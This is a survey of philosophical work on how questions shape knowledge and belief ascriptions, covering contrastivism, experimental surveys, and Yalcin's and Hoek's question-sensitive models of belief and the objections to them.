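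In *Epistemic comparativism*, Schaffer and Szabó (2014) give contextualism an explicit semantics by treating "know" like an adverb such as "always". With capitals marking stress, "Max always orders COFFEE" means that whenever Max orders something, he orders coffee, while "MAX always orders coffee" means that whenever somebody orders coffee, it is Max. "Always" means "in every case" in both sentences, but the stress changes which cases those are.

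Linguists call the part of a sentence that such stress marks its focus, and the focus has to fit the question the sentence answers. "MAX wants coffee" is a good reply to "Who wants coffee?" but an odd reply to "Does Max want coffee or tea?" Dretske noticed that focus also matters after "know", and Schaffer had already used Dretske's example as evidence for a hidden contrast. Knowing that Clyde SOLD his typewriter to Alex requires being able to rule out that he gave or lent it to him. Knowing that he sold it to ALEX requires being able to rule out that he sold it to Bonnie.

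Glanzberg, in *Sources of Context-Dependence*, gives a simplified version of Schaffer and Szabó's semantics in terms of possible worlds. Let *E* be the set of worlds compatible with all of the subject's evidence. Let *D* be the domain of the question under discussion, that is, the worlds where at least one of its answers is true. Then "she knows that *p*" is true if and only if she truly believes *p* on the basis of her evidence and

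*E* ∩ *D* ⊆ *p*

In other words, *p* must be true in every world that the question covers and her evidence leaves open. If the question covers every world, this is the standard condition that *p* is true in every world her evidence leaves open.

To see how the condition works, suppose Claire has stolen the diamonds, and Ann finds Claire's fingerprints, and nobody else's, all over the safe. Ann says, "I know that Claire stole the diamonds."

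If the question is who stole the diamonds, *D* contains the worlds where somebody stole them. Ann's evidence seems to rule out the worlds where somebody other than Claire did. Claire stole them in all the remaining worlds, so what Ann says is true.

If the question is what Claire stole, *D* contains the worlds where Claire stole something. In some of them, she took the rubies instead of the diamonds and still left her fingerprints on the safe. Ann can't rule these worlds out, so what she says is false.

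On this semantics, the question matters only through its domain. Its grain doesn't matter, since *E* ∩ *D* contains the same worlds however the question groups them. This fits Schaffer's view that regrouping the false answers has no effect on knowledge. But if two questions about Romeo's number cover the same possibilities, the semantics can't explain why Juliet seems to know the answer to one and not the other.

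On van Rooij's account, how finely we distinguish possibilities depends on the decision at hand. He treats two possibilities as the same if they would rank the available actions in the same order. Suppose a father at the zoo can't rule out that the zebras are cleverly disguised mules. If his only decision depends on whether the animals are zebras or lions, the difference between zebras and disguised mules is irrelevant, and he knows that they are zebras. If he has a further option that would be better only if they were mules, the two possibilities no longer count as the same, and he no longer knows that they are zebras. To avoid the result that the father also knows that they are mules in the first case, van Rooij adds that what someone knows must be true. He concedes that his account and Lewis's will typically agree.

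### The surveys

These theories rest on judgements about what it is true to say, and until about 2010 those judgements came mostly from philosophers. When researchers began to survey other people, the answers gave little support to the philosophers' judgements about the bank case. Joshua May and three colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a character in the story knew the bank would be open. With low stakes, the average was 5.33 if nobody mentioned that banks change their hours and 5.30 if somebody did. With high stakes, the averages were 5.07 and 4.60. In all four versions, people tended to agree that the character knew. Wesley Buckwalter asked whether a character's own claim to know was true, and found no significant effect of either the stakes or the mention of error.

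Schaffer and Knobe agree that the stakes make little or no difference, but they set out to show that the question being asked does make one. In their story, Peter robs a jewellery shop and takes rubies from the safe. Mary, a detective, hears that there has been a theft, finds Peter's fingerprints on the safe and recognises him on the security video as he forces the safe open. She has no other information, so she can tell who the thief was but not what he took.

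They recruited people at a shopping centre in Canberra and asked each person to rate one statement from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). In the first experiment, the statement was either that Mary knows that Peter "rather than anyone else" stole the rubies or that she knows that he stole the rubies "rather than anything else". In the second, it was either that she knows who stole the rubies or that she knows what Peter stole. In the third, all participants rated the same sentence, "Mary now knows that Peter stole the rubies", which a reporter writes in his story. Half had read that everyone was asking who stole the rubies, and the other half that everyone was asking what Peter stole.

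| What differed | Mean rating, thief at issue | Mean rating, loot at issue | People | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "rather than" phrase | 4.6 | 3.1 | 100 | *t*(98) = 3.4, *p* = .001 |
| "Knows who" or "knows what" | 4.91 | 2.62 | 200 | *t*(198) = 7.2, *p* < .001 |
| The question people were asking | 5.24 | 2.97 | 200 | *t*(198) = 11.0, *p* < .001 |

In each experiment, people tended to agree when the thief was at issue and to disagree when the loot was. The differences are much too large to be due to chance. The third experiment is the most important for Schaffer's theory, because the sentence did not change and did not mention a question. The second is weaker evidence for the theory. On a standard theory of questions, the complete answer to "who stole the rubies?" is that Peter and nobody else did, and the complete answer to "what did Peter steal?" is that he stole the rubies and nothing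 else. These are different propositions, so even someone who thinks that knowledge has nothing to do with questions could expect Mary to know one and not the other. All three experiments also use the same story, which is a limitation.

A fourth experiment returned to the bank case. Schaffer and Knobe suspected that earlier studies had mentioned the possibility of new opening hours too blandly for anyone to take it seriously. In one version of their story, a character describes how her brother got into trouble when a bank changed its hours, and asks her friend to imagine finding the door locked. Among 200 people, the average rating for "Hannah knows that the bank will be open on Saturday" was 5.54 without the anecdote and 3.05 with it (*t*(198) = 11.3, *p* < .001).

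This result supports the philosophers' judgements about the bank case, but it doesn't favour question-based contextualism over standards-based contextualism. As Schaffer and Knobe say, every kind of contextualist expects a vivid possibility of error to matter. Together with the earlier studies, the result also poses a problem for Lewis's Rule of Attention. Participants in those studies read that the bank might have changed its hours, and most still ascribed knowledge. Lewis would have to say that they read about the possibility without really attending to it.

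Schaffer and Knobe also think that moral judgements can affect which alternatives people consider, even when nobody has asked a question. In an earlier study by James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter, the chairman of a company approves a programme after hearing that it will raise profits and either harm or help the environment. People were more willing to say that he knew it would harm the environment than that he knew it would help. Schaffer and Knobe argue that when an outcome is bad, we compare it with not starting the programme, which the chairman can rule out because he has just decided to start it. When the outcome is good, we are more likely to compare it with the programme failing to help, and he has only a colleague's word that this won't happen. To check that people weren't just blaming the chairman, they asked whether an environmentalist who had heard the same forecast knew what would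 happen. The ratings were 4.8 for harm and 2.8 for help. However, only 28 people took part, and Schaffer and Knobe accept that the effect may have another cause.

### Other explanations of the results

Some philosophers accept the survey results but deny that the truth of "Mary knows that Peter stole the rubies" depends on the question. They could say, as in the Bush and Ferrell case, that the sentence is true in both conversations but misleading when the question is what Peter stole. Schaffer and Knobe again reply that this could explain why people avoid the sentence but not why they disagree with it. In their example, Ben says, correctly but without evidence, that Carl is in Mexico. We might criticise Ben for saying it, but we wouldn't disagree that Carl is in Mexico. This is a good reply, though it relies on their own untested judgement about the example.

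Another possibility is that the sentence is false in both conversations, and people miss this when they are thinking about the thief. When psychologists asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answered "two" and didn't notice that it should have been Noah. Perhaps people who want to know who the thief was pay as little attention to the word "rubies". Schaffer and Knobe object that this can't explain the bank experiment, where the anecdote didn't draw attention from one part of the sentence to another. But it doesn't have to, because the theft and bank results may have different causes, and the theft results are the ones that support question-sensitivity.

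Joshua May and Ernest Sosa separately suggested to Schaffer and Knobe that people may interpret the sentence in two ways. When the question is who stole the rubies, they may take it to mean that Mary knows, of the rubies, that Peter stole them, which she can know even if she thinks of them only as whatever was in the safe. When the question is what Peter stole, they may take it to mean that she knows that what he stole was rubies. If so, people are judging two different propositions, and knowledge need not be relative to a question. Schaffer and Knobe again reply that this wouldn't explain the bank experiment, but the reply is no stronger here than before.

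Mikkel Gerken and James Beebe's *Knowledge in and out of Contrast* (2016) offers a rival explanation based on bias. They argue that people don't always properly process facts that matter to whether someone knows, and that a contrast can draw attention away from some of these facts. In their experiments, ascriptions of belief showed a similar effect, and the size of the effect depended on the contrast. They describe their evidence for the bias as limited, but the finding about belief is a problem for Schaffer, who denies that belief involves a question. If the same effect appears with "believes", it can't be explained entirely by a hidden place for a question in the meaning of "know". The finding is less of a problem for philosophers such as Hoek, who think that belief is also relative to a question.

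### Does the effect belong to "know"?

Glanzberg accepts that the effect is real and that "know" depends on context, but he thinks this tells us little about knowledge. He first argues that the two conversations about Claire differ in more than the question. Because focus has to match the question, Ann would say "I know that CLAIRE stole the diamonds" in one and "I know that Claire stole the DIAMONDS" in the other. Linguists usually count these as different sentences. The speakers also start out knowing different things, since people who ask who stole the diamonds normally know that somebody did, while people who ask what Claire stole normally know that she stole something.

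Glanzberg separates these factors by varying what Ann and her friend Ben already know. If they only suspect a theft and Ben asks "Who, if anyone, stole the diamonds?", Ann's claim to know that Claire stole them seems false. The fingerprints are compatible with Claire having taken out some rubies to display and nobody having stolen anything. If Ann and Ben instead know from a ransom demand that the diamonds are gone, the same claim seems true. When the question is what Claire stole, the claim seems false whether they know that she stole something or only suspect it.

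Schaffer and Szabó's semantics gets these results too. "Who, if anyone, stole the diamonds?" has "nobody" as one of its answers, so Ann has to rule that out as well. But Glanzberg argues that while the question determines which possibilities Ann has to rule out, her background knowledge affects which ones she can. Even when "nobody" isn't a possible answer, she still has to rule out that it was, say, Fred, and Claire's fingerprints aren't direct evidence about Fred. They help rule him out only because Ann knows that somebody stole the diamonds and Claire is the only suspect.

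His second point is that many other words behave in the same way, including "always" and other verbs for states of mind. For example, someone with a disease that will either disable or kill her is not glad that she will be disabled, even if that is the best outcome she still thinks possible, because she compares it with never having been ill. "Glad" therefore depends on a range of possibilities wider than those she still thinks possible, and the conversation helps to settle that range. Glanzberg models the semantics of "know" on that of "glad", with evidence in place of preferences, and his semantics makes much the same predictions as Schaffer and Szabó's.

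Glanzberg contrasts "know" with "rich". If we discover that "rich" always involves a comparison with some group or some amount of money, we have learned something about what it is to be rich. But if we discover that "know", like "always" and "every", ranges over a domain that the conversation restricts, we have mostly learned how such words work in general. He speculates that the second discovery is too weak to support substantial conclusions in epistemology.

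This is a strong objection to Schaffer's use of focus. He took the effect of stress on "know" as evidence for an extra place in the knowledge relation, but stress has the same effect on words for which nobody would draw a similar conclusion. Still, Glanzberg may be conceding more than he suggests. On his semantics, "she knows that *p*" means that the evidence rules out every possibility within a certain range in which *p* is false, and the conversation helps to set the range. If that is right, we can't ask whether Ann knows that Claire stole the diamonds without some range in mind. That is a substantive claim about knowledge, and many epistemologists reject it.

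His semantics also has trouble with Gerken and Beebe's results. It treats "believe" as ranging over exactly the worlds that a person's beliefs leave open, so the conversation cannot change that range. If ascriptions of belief also show a contrast effect, then either "believe" depends on the conversation or at least part of the effect has nothing to do with truth conditions.

### What "which" and "where" ask for

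Sometimes the context-dependence comes from the question word instead of "know". Aloni and Jacinto, in *Knowing who*, describe a game with two face-down cards, the Ace of Spades and the Ace of Hearts. John wins ten euros if he picks the spade and loses ten if he picks the heart, and he can't tell which card is which. "John knows which card is the winning card" seems true if someone has asked whether he knows the rules, but false if someone has asked whether he will win.

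Aloni and Jacinto explain this by distinguishing two ways to identify the cards, by suit and by position. They call a set of descriptions a conceptual cover if, in every possible world, each object fits exactly one of them. "The card on the left" and "the card on the right" form a cover, and so do "the Ace of Spades" and "the Ace of Hearts". But "the card on the left" and "the Ace of Hearts" do not, because both might fit the same card, and then neither would fit the other card.

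If we set aside what John knows about the rules, there are four possibilities:

1. The spade is on the right and wins.
2. The heart is on the right and wins.
3. The heart is on the left and wins.
4. The spade is on the left and wins.

The question "which card is the winning card?" groups possibilities 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 if we identify the cards by suit, but 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 if we identify them by position. John's knowledge of the rules leaves open 1 and 4. Because these belong to the same answer by suit but to different answers by position, he knows which card wins only when we identify the cards by suit.

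These two questions have the same domain but divide it differently, and neither division is finer than the other. Schaffer and Szabó's semantics depends only on the domain, so it need not distinguish the questions, but the theory of "which" clauses must. Aloni and Jacinto therefore attribute the shift to "which" and say that the context-sensitivity of "know" can't account for it.

Van Rooij finds a similar shift with "where". Peter's office has sent him to buy Italian wine, and when he returns his boss says "Peter knows where he can buy Italian wine". If Peter has come back without any, the sentence is true as long as he knows of one shop that sells it. If he has come back with overpriced wine, it means that he knows of somewhere cheap. What Peter has to know depends on what the speakers care about, but we can account for this by saying that the "where" clause expresses a different question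 each time.

The card case looks like Juliet's, but John is missing a piece of information. He knows that the spade wins without knowing whether the card on the left wins. An ordinary theory of knowledge can account for this because these are two different propositions, whereas in Juliet's case there is only one proposition to know.

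## Belief states organised by questions

To explain Juliet's trouble in the phone booth, we need an account of the mind on which someone can believe a proposition as the answer to one question but not to another. Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek have each developed one, though mainly to solve a different problem. The standard picture of belief implies that people have far more beliefs than they do.

### Believing everything that follows

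On the standard picture, a person believes whatever is true in every possible world that her beliefs leave open. King William III, for example, believed he would avoid war with France. No world his beliefs left open contained a war with France, so none contained a nuclear war with France. William died in 1702, more than two centuries before nuclear weapons existed, yet the standard picture implies that he believed he would avoid nuclear war with France.

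Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. William's difficulty is that he lacks a concept, but *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek 2024) describes cases with other causes. Joe believes a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each, but hasn't worked out that it holds 156 eggs. Emma believes her car keys are nowhere in the house, but hasn't thought about the second drawer of the cabinet by the front door. If the standard picture were right, a scrambled Rubik's cube would puzzle nobody, since all the information needed to solve it is in plain view. The standard picture also implies that nobody has inconsistent beliefs.

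People believe some things they have never explicitly thought about. A driver who swerves to avoid a moose seems to believe that the moose is larger than a golf ball, although she has never compared the two. So we want a theory on which people believe some but not all of the consequences of their beliefs.

Hoek argues that no such theory is available if the content of a belief is just a set of worlds. Surely anyone who believes "*p* and *q*" believes *q*. But if *p* entails *q*, then "*p* and *q*" is true in exactly the same worlds as *p*, so believing one is the same as believing the other. Anyone who believes *p* would therefore believe *q*, however hard it is to deduce *q* from *p*. To avoid this, we have to deny that everyone who believes "*p* and *q*" believes *q*, or allow two different beliefs to be true in exactly the same worlds.

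Many philosophers, including David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, have tried to save the standard picture by dividing each person's beliefs into fragments. Each fragment is a separate set of worlds that guides some of the person's actions. Joe may know that he has to go to Sarah's party and that her party is on Wednesday, and still believe his diary when it shows Wednesday evening free, because he hasn't put the two facts together. But each fragment includes every consequence of what it contains, so fragmentation doesn't help with William, whose unwanted belief follows from a single premise. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby also objects that these fragments don't correspond to anything in people's psychology.

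### Yalcin's model

Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, in effect gives each question its own fragment. A belief state takes a question *Q* and returns the set *B*(*Q*) of cells that the person leaves open. For some questions it may return nothing. She believes *p* relative to *Q* if *p* is true in every world in those cells:

∪*B*(*Q*) ⊆ *p*

Yalcin distinguishes foreground from background beliefs. If *p* is a union of cells of *Q*, and so at least partially answers *Q*, it is "visible" and her belief in it is in the foreground. Otherwise the belief is in the background, only implicit in her answer to *Q*.

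For William, the question whether there will be a war with France has two cells, and he leaves open only the one without a war. No world in that cell has a nuclear war. But the other cell contains some worlds with a nuclear war and some with an ordinary one, so "there will be no nuclear war" is not a union of cells. William therefore has at most a background belief that he will avoid nuclear war. The driver's belief about the golf ball can be a background belief too.

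On this model, people reason by moving to finer questions. Mandelkern quotes Yalcin's description of deduction as "dialing the resolution of one's state of mind" until the premises and the conclusion are both visible. Finer questions take more resources to represent. Yalcin measures this by how many propositions are needed to draw the partition, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells, rounded up. It takes four propositions to distinguish the months and nine to distinguish the dates. Since people lack the resources to divide the possibilities very finely, they miss many of the consequences of their beliefs.

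Even so, the model may imply that people have more beliefs than they do. Four independent yes-or-no questions combine into one question with 16 cells. Someone who has settled all four has ruled out all but one cell, which belongs to 32,768 different unions of cells. On this model, she therefore has 32,768 foreground beliefs in answer to that one question.

In another respect, the model is too permissive, because it doesn't require a person's answers to different questions to fit together. Someone could believe that it is 14 July when the question is the date, yet leave all twelve months open when the question is the month. Nobody is in that state of mind, and Hoek's model rules it out. Mandelkern points out that this freedom could explain why some people think it is plainly false that William believed he would avoid nuclear war. Perhaps he left it open whether there would be a nuclear war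 when that was the question. But this explanation seems wrong, because William couldn't have asked that question.

### Answers and their parts

For Hoek, a belief is an answer paired with a question, so two different beliefs can be true in the same worlds. This blocks the argument about "*p* and *q*", because "*p* and *q*" may answer a larger question than *p* does.

He calls the question *R* a part of the question *Q* if *Q* refines *R*. A belief that answers *R* with *B* is part of a belief that answers *Q* with *A* if *R* is part of *Q* and *A* entails *B*. A person's beliefs then have to meet three conditions:

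- *Closure under parts.* Whoever believes something believes all its parts. Someone who believes that the date is 14 July believes that the month is July.
- *Limited closure under conjunction.* If someone believes *A* in answer to *Q* and *B* in answer to *R*, and *R* is part of *Q*, then she believes "*A* and *B*" in answer to *Q*. For instance, if she believes that it is the 14th in answer to "what is the date?" and that it is July in answer to "what is the month?", then she believes that the date is 14 July.
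- *Coherence.* Nobody believes a contradiction in answer to any question.

William meets these conditions without believing that he will avoid nuclear war. The question whether there will be a nuclear war isn't part of the question whether there will be a war, since "yes, there will be a war" doesn't settle whether the war will be nuclear.

The first two conditions imply that a person's view on a question determines her view on each of its parts. Suppose Abby thinks Rio and São Paulo are the two biggest cities in Brazil but has no idea which is bigger. If she is asked only for the biggest city, she must leave open those two and no others.

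Questions can also share a part when neither contains the other. "How old are Alice and Bob?" and "How old are Bob and Carmen?" share the question of Bob's age, so a person's views on them have to agree about Bob. Even if two questions have no part in common, each may share a part with some third question. A change of mind can therefore spread a long way through what Hoek calls the web of questions, though it doesn't reach everything. Suppose someone knows that her meeting is at three and sees that it is two o'clock. According to Hoek, whether she realises at once that she has an hour left depends on whether she already has a view that connects the time, the start of the meeting and the time remaining. If she had a view on every question, all her beliefs would be connected, and she would fit the standard picture.

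### From answers to choices

Stalnaker considered question-directed beliefs in 1991 but didn't see how they could guide action in general, rather than just answers to questions. On the usual view of how belief guides action, someone who believes *p* is disposed to avoid any option that is worse than some alternative in every world where *p* is true. Suppose *p* entails *q*, and one option is worse than another in every world where *q* is true. Then it is also worse in every world where *p* is true, so she will avoid it just because she believes *p*. She already behaves exactly as if she believed *q*, so denying that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs doesn't explain what she could gain by deducing *q*.

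Hoek's solution is to limit which decisions a belief guides. He treats an option as assigning a value to each world, according to how good its outcome would be there. A decision raises a question if every complete answer settles the value of every option. For example, if you are choosing a wine and care only whether it goes with the food, your decision raises the question of what is for dinner. On Hoek's rule, someone who believes *A* in answer to *Q* is disposed to avoid options that are worse than some alternative in every world where *A* is true, but only in decisions that raise *Q*.

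He illustrates the rule with a traveller called Tom. A sphinx offers to make Tom rich if he can name an English word that ends in "mt", and he can't think of one. That night he writes home, "I never dreamt that sphinxes were real!" Tom can answer the question that writing the letter raises, how to spell "dreamt", but he has no view on the question the sphinx's offer raises, which words end in "mt".

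Closure under parts follows from this rule and Hoek's principle that if someone's beliefs dispose her to act exactly as if she believed something, then she does believe it. If *R* is part of *Q*, then every decision that raises *R* also raises *Q*, because a finer answer settles whatever a coarser one does. So her belief about *Q* already guides her in every decision that a belief about *R* would guide. Hoek derives limited closure under conjunction by a similar argument.

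### Mandy and the Michigan murders

We can compare the two models using another of Hoek's examples. You ask Mandy, a criminology student from Arizona, how many murders there were in Michigan last year, and she hesitantly guesses about 150. You then ask about Detroit, Michigan. She realises that she had forgotten about Detroit, which had over 200 on its own, so the figure for Michigan must be much higher. (Hoek based this on an experiment in which the median estimate by students at the University of Arizona was 200 murders a year for Detroit and 100 for Michigan. But different students estimated the two numbers, so it doesn't tell us whether any of them was in Mandy's position.)

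Call a number of murders "high" if it is over 200 and "low" otherwise. Detroit can't have had more murders than Michigan, so there are three possibilities:

1. Both numbers are low.
2. Detroit's number is low and Michigan's is high.
3. Both numbers are high.

The question about Detroit groups possibility 1 with possibility 2, and the question about Michigan groups 2 with 3. Neither question is part of the other.

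In Yalcin's model, Mandy at first leaves only possibility 3 open when the question is about Detroit, but leaves every possibility open when it is about Michigan. Michigan's number is high in possibility 3, but "Michigan's number is high" doesn't answer the question about Detroit, because that question doesn't distinguish possibility 1 from possibility 2. Her belief that Michigan's number is high is therefore only a background belief. In Hoek's model, too, she has a firm view about Detroit and none about Michigan. Both models explain her first guess, unlike the standard picture.

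When you mention Detroit, Mandy considers the two numbers together. In Yalcin's model, she moves to a finer question that distinguishes all three possibilities. If she still rules out a low number for Detroit, only possibility 3 remains, and her belief about Michigan comes to the foreground. But the model allows her to guess 150 again if somebody asks her about Michigan alone the next day.

In Hoek's model, Mandy only needs to form the trivial belief that one of the three possibilities obtains. The question about Detroit is part of the combined question, so by limited closure under conjunction her belief about Detroit leaves her with only possibility 3. The question about Michigan is also part of the combined question, so by closure under parts she now believes that Michigan's number is high. She will keep this belief as long as she has a view on the combined question. If she later hears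 that Detroit had over 300 murders, she will raise her estimate for Michigan too.

This is how Hoek explains the use of deduction. The belief that one of the three possibilities holds contains no information, since it couldn't have been false, but it makes Mandy harder to exploit. Before she forms it, she might accept a bet that pays her £5 if Michigan's number is low and costs her £1 if it is high, because she thinks a low number is possible. She might also accept a bet that pays her 10p if Detroit's number is high and costs her £100 if it is low, because she is sure that it is high. Together, the bets lose her £95 if both numbers are low, £101 if only Detroit's is low, and 90p if both are high. After her deduction, she would turn down the first bet.

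The model also allows for inconsistent beliefs. Suppose you had told Mandy that Michigan had only 120 murders, and she had believed you without thinking about Detroit. Her beliefs about Michigan and Detroit couldn't both be true, but she wouldn't give contradictory answers to any question. Hoek later called inconsistencies like this "opaque". By contrast, it would be blatantly inconsistent to believe both that Jack and Jill are over 21 and that Jill and Jane are under 18, because these beliefs conflict about Jill's age.

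Hoek uses this distinction to argue against fragmentation. If beliefs in different fragments don't constrain each other, someone could believe *p* in one fragment and its negation in another, and we couldn't infer anything about what she doesn't believe from what she does believe. Inconsistent beliefs also don't have to be isolated from each other. Someone might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. These beliefs can't all be true, but any two of them concern someone in common, so it would be odd to put them in separate fragments.

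### Are the remaining closure rules too strong?

In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that Hoek's rules still imply that people have beliefs they lack. Chip knows by heart that the security code on his debit card is 107, but he hasn't worked out whether 107 is prime. Every possible code is either prime or not, so "is the code prime?" is part of "what is the code?" Closure under parts then implies that Chip believes his code is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime. Unlike William, Chip has all the concepts he needs, and he may even be wondering whether the code is prime. Hoek could say that Chip doesn't really believe that the code is 107 until he has worked all this out, but then people would have hardly any beliefs.

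Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal extend the objection to Yalcin in a companion paper, *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*. "The code is prime" partially answers "what is the code?", so in Yalcin's model it is visible and Chip believes it.

The example of Joe's eggs raises the same problem for Hoek. The question of how many cartons there are and how many eggs each one holds has as a part the question of how many eggs there are in total. So if Joe has a view on the first question, he believes that there are 156 eggs. Hoek can avoid this only by saying that Joe believes the two facts separately, as answers to different questions. But Joe could surely have both facts in mind at once without having done the multiplication.

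The objection to limited closure under conjunction is more damaging because it concerns Juliet. She dials 212-529 and stops, so she seems to have a partial answer to "what is Romeo's number?" She also believes that the answer to "does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is yes, and this question is part of the first. By Hoek's rule, she believes the number is 212-529-6300 and should be able to dial it.

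Hoek describes Juliet's two questions differently, as whose number ends in 6300 and what the last four digits of Romeo's number are. But "does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is part of both questions, so if Juliet has a view on each, both views must include the belief that it does. As Kipper and colleagues point out, even a trivial belief about the last four digits is enough to cause the problem. So Hoek has to say that Juliet has no view about what the digits are, not even that they are some digits or other. This is hard to accept about someone standing in a phone booth trying to remember them.

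Yalcin's model doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require Juliet's answers to the two questions to agree. But it also wrongly allows a person's views about the date and the month to disagree, which Hoek's rules were meant to prevent.

The last of these objections is that both models treat questions as partitions of possible worlds, so they can't distinguish questions that divide the worlds in the same way. For example, "is the code a three-digit prime?" divides them the same way as "is the code 101, 103, 107 or …?" with the other three-digit primes filled in. And "is 107 prime?" has only one cell, because 107 is prime in every possible world. On Hoek's definitions it is therefore part of every question, so anyone who believes anything believes that 107 is prime. In his later paper, Hoek suggests that someone can believe the axioms of arithmetic without believing that there are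 infinitely many primes because the axioms aren't about primes. That may be right, but we can't express it by dividing up possible worlds.

Kipper and colleagues consider several replies Hoek could give. One is that Chip does believe that the code is prime, and just doesn't believe that the sentence "the code is prime" is true. But this would be a strange combination of beliefs for someone who understands the sentence. And if Chip is deciding whether he needs to switch to a prime code for security, he cares whether the number is prime, not whether some sentence is true. A defender of the standard picture could use the same reply to explain away Hoek's own examples. Stalnaker combined this kind of reply with fragmentation, and Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that the combination fails.

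Another reply is to add impossible worlds, including some in which the code is 107 but isn't prime. But then there would also be worlds in which it is 5 July but isn't July. The month would no longer be part of the date, and Hoek's closure rules would have nothing to apply to.

Hoek could also give up the closure rules, but he derived them from his account of how beliefs guide choices, and that account was his answer to Stalnaker. Kipper and colleagues notice one possible gap in his derivation. To derive limited closure under conjunction, he assumes that someone who would choose an option on its own would still choose it if a bet were offered alongside it. Without this assumption, Hoek could perhaps drop the rule and keep the link between belief and choice. That would solve the problem about Juliet but not the one about Chip, and Hoek would lose his explanation of how Mandy's trivial belief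 helps her.

### When the question stays the same

Kipper and colleagues also think Hoek ties belief too closely to action. Juliet might be able to tell someone Romeo's number but not dial it, or she might normally remember it but forget it when she panics or hears loud music. Chip might recognise his code in a multiple-choice test, even one with the option "none of the above", and still be unable to write it down unprompted. In these cases the question doesn't seem to change, so it can't explain why the person succeeds in one situation and fails in the other.

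People sometimes miss consequences even when a question isn't too fine for them. By Yalcin's measure, it takes about 133 bits to represent the question "what is the position on this chessboard?" and only one bit to represent "is there a forced checkmate?" Yet any competent player can answer the first by looking, while often nobody at the board can answer the second. The player may even know a method that would eventually find the answer but not have time to use it.

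In his later work, Hoek names three obstacles to deduction. We may lack the concepts to ask a question, as William did; the question may be too big to consider; or we may not realise which question to ask. He could say that the chess player faces the second obstacle, since she would have to consider every possible continuation of the game. But the position and the rules of chess settle whether there is a forced checkmate. So if the rules are held fixed, the question of whether there is a forced checkmate is part of the question of what the position is, and by closure under parts she already believes the right answer.

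Kipper and colleagues suggest that belief depends on circumstances in general, of which the question is only one. A match is disposed to light when struck, but only if there is oxygen. They propose that, similarly, someone who believes *p* is disposed to act on *p* in the circumstances that are normal for that belief. In those circumstances she uses a method, or algorithm, that avoids options dominated given *p* and reaches a decision in the time she has.

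Someone who can quickly say that her code is on a list of numbers may have no quick way to say whether it is prime. She can therefore believe that it is on the list without believing that it is prime, even if the two beliefs are true in the same worlds and answer the same question. The proposal also explains why beliefs tend to come in groups. People who believe that 294 is divisible by 6 usually believe that it is divisible by 2, because the standard test for divisibility by 6 includes checking for divisibility by 2. Someone who had only memorised the multiples of 6 might not believe that 294 is divisible by 2.

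This covers more cases than Hoek's theory does, but it predicts less until we know which circumstances are normal for which beliefs. We can find out what matches need to light and then predict which will. But if all we can say about Juliet is that her belief works when she reads a number and not when she dials one, we have only redescribed what she does. Kipper and colleagues reply that calling a vase fragile explains a good deal, even though fragility also depends on normal conditions. They present their proposal as tentative, and it still needs an independent account of the normal conditions for belief.

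Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, also use circumstances. They represent one state of mind by several probability assignments, each for a different condition in which the person makes choices. According to Kipper and colleagues, the information available in any one condition still includes all its consequences, so Chip is a problem for this theory too.

### Why would a mind depend on questions?

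Yalcin's explanation is that people can represent only so many distinctions at once. *Why is Cognition Question-Sensitive?* (Murillo Vargas 2025) offers a more general explanation, that questions reduce how much a mind has to compute without making it inflexible. To decide whether it is raining, we need to consider only two answers. To decide where London is, we can consult information about places and ignore information about people.

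He argues that this fits where question-sensitivity shows up. Vision may save effort by using only certain kinds of information, whatever we are trying to find out. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal no matter what question we ask. Belief can't work like that, because almost anything we know could turn out to matter. For example, whether to believe a weather report depends on what we think of its source. Questions let us restrict what we consider at any moment and change the restriction when we need to.

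Murillo Vargas says he no longer believes most of the paper's claims. The chess example suggests one reason for doubt, since a question with two possible answers can take far more work than one with an enormous number of them. His hypothesis also doesn't explain Juliet's case, because remembering four digits isn't a long computation.

A simpler explanation for Juliet and Tom is that memory depends on cues. Juliet can get from the digits to Romeo but not from Romeo to the digits, and Tom can get from a word to its spelling but not from the end of the spelling to the word. Hoek notes that psychologists have documented this kind of asymmetry thoroughly, because they often test memory by asking people to complete words. A different question often comes with a different cue, which would explain why beliefs seem to depend on questions. But a change of cue can also make the difference while the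 question stays the same, as when Chip is shown a list of possible codes.

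## Belief as the best answer available

Juliet has no doubt whose number ends in 6300, but people also believe things they are far from sure of. Suppose that in a three-horse race, A has a 45% chance of winning, B has 28% and C has 27%. If someone asks who you think will win, you can reasonably say "A". If they ask whether you think A will win, you can reasonably say "no", because A is more likely to lose than to win. Your evidence and the possible results are the same both times. The only difference is that the first question divides the results into three and the second into two.

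Some philosophers conclude that to think something is to pick an answer to a question, often on rather modest evidence.

### How little evidence belief requires

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in *Belief is Weak* (2016) that belief requires much less evidence than philosophers usually assume. Holguín (2022) summarises their reasoning in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*: belief is whatever the word "believes" stands for, "believes" means the same as "thinks", and it takes little evidence to think something.

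The last premise is easy to support. "I think it will rain, but I'm not sure it will" is a sensible remark. Someone with one of the 100 tickets in a lottery can think that she will lose, although she shouldn't flatly assert it or sell her ticket for a penny. In support of the second premise, it makes no sense to say that your friends think you're a good person but your mother *believes* you are, although it would be fine to say that she *is sure* you are.

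Many philosophers would accept all this but insist that you can't reasonably believe something that is more likely false than true. The race is a counterexample if "I think A will win" reports a belief. Holguín argues that there is no minimum probability for reasonable belief. If A has ten tickets in a lottery and 990 other people have one each, you can think that A will win, although the chance is 1%.

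Perhaps you answer "A" to "Who do you think will win?" only because you are going along with the assumption that you think somebody will. Holguín replies that we don't go along with the matching assumption in "Who are you sure will win?", to which the natural answer is "no one". You can also say "I think A will win" without being asked.

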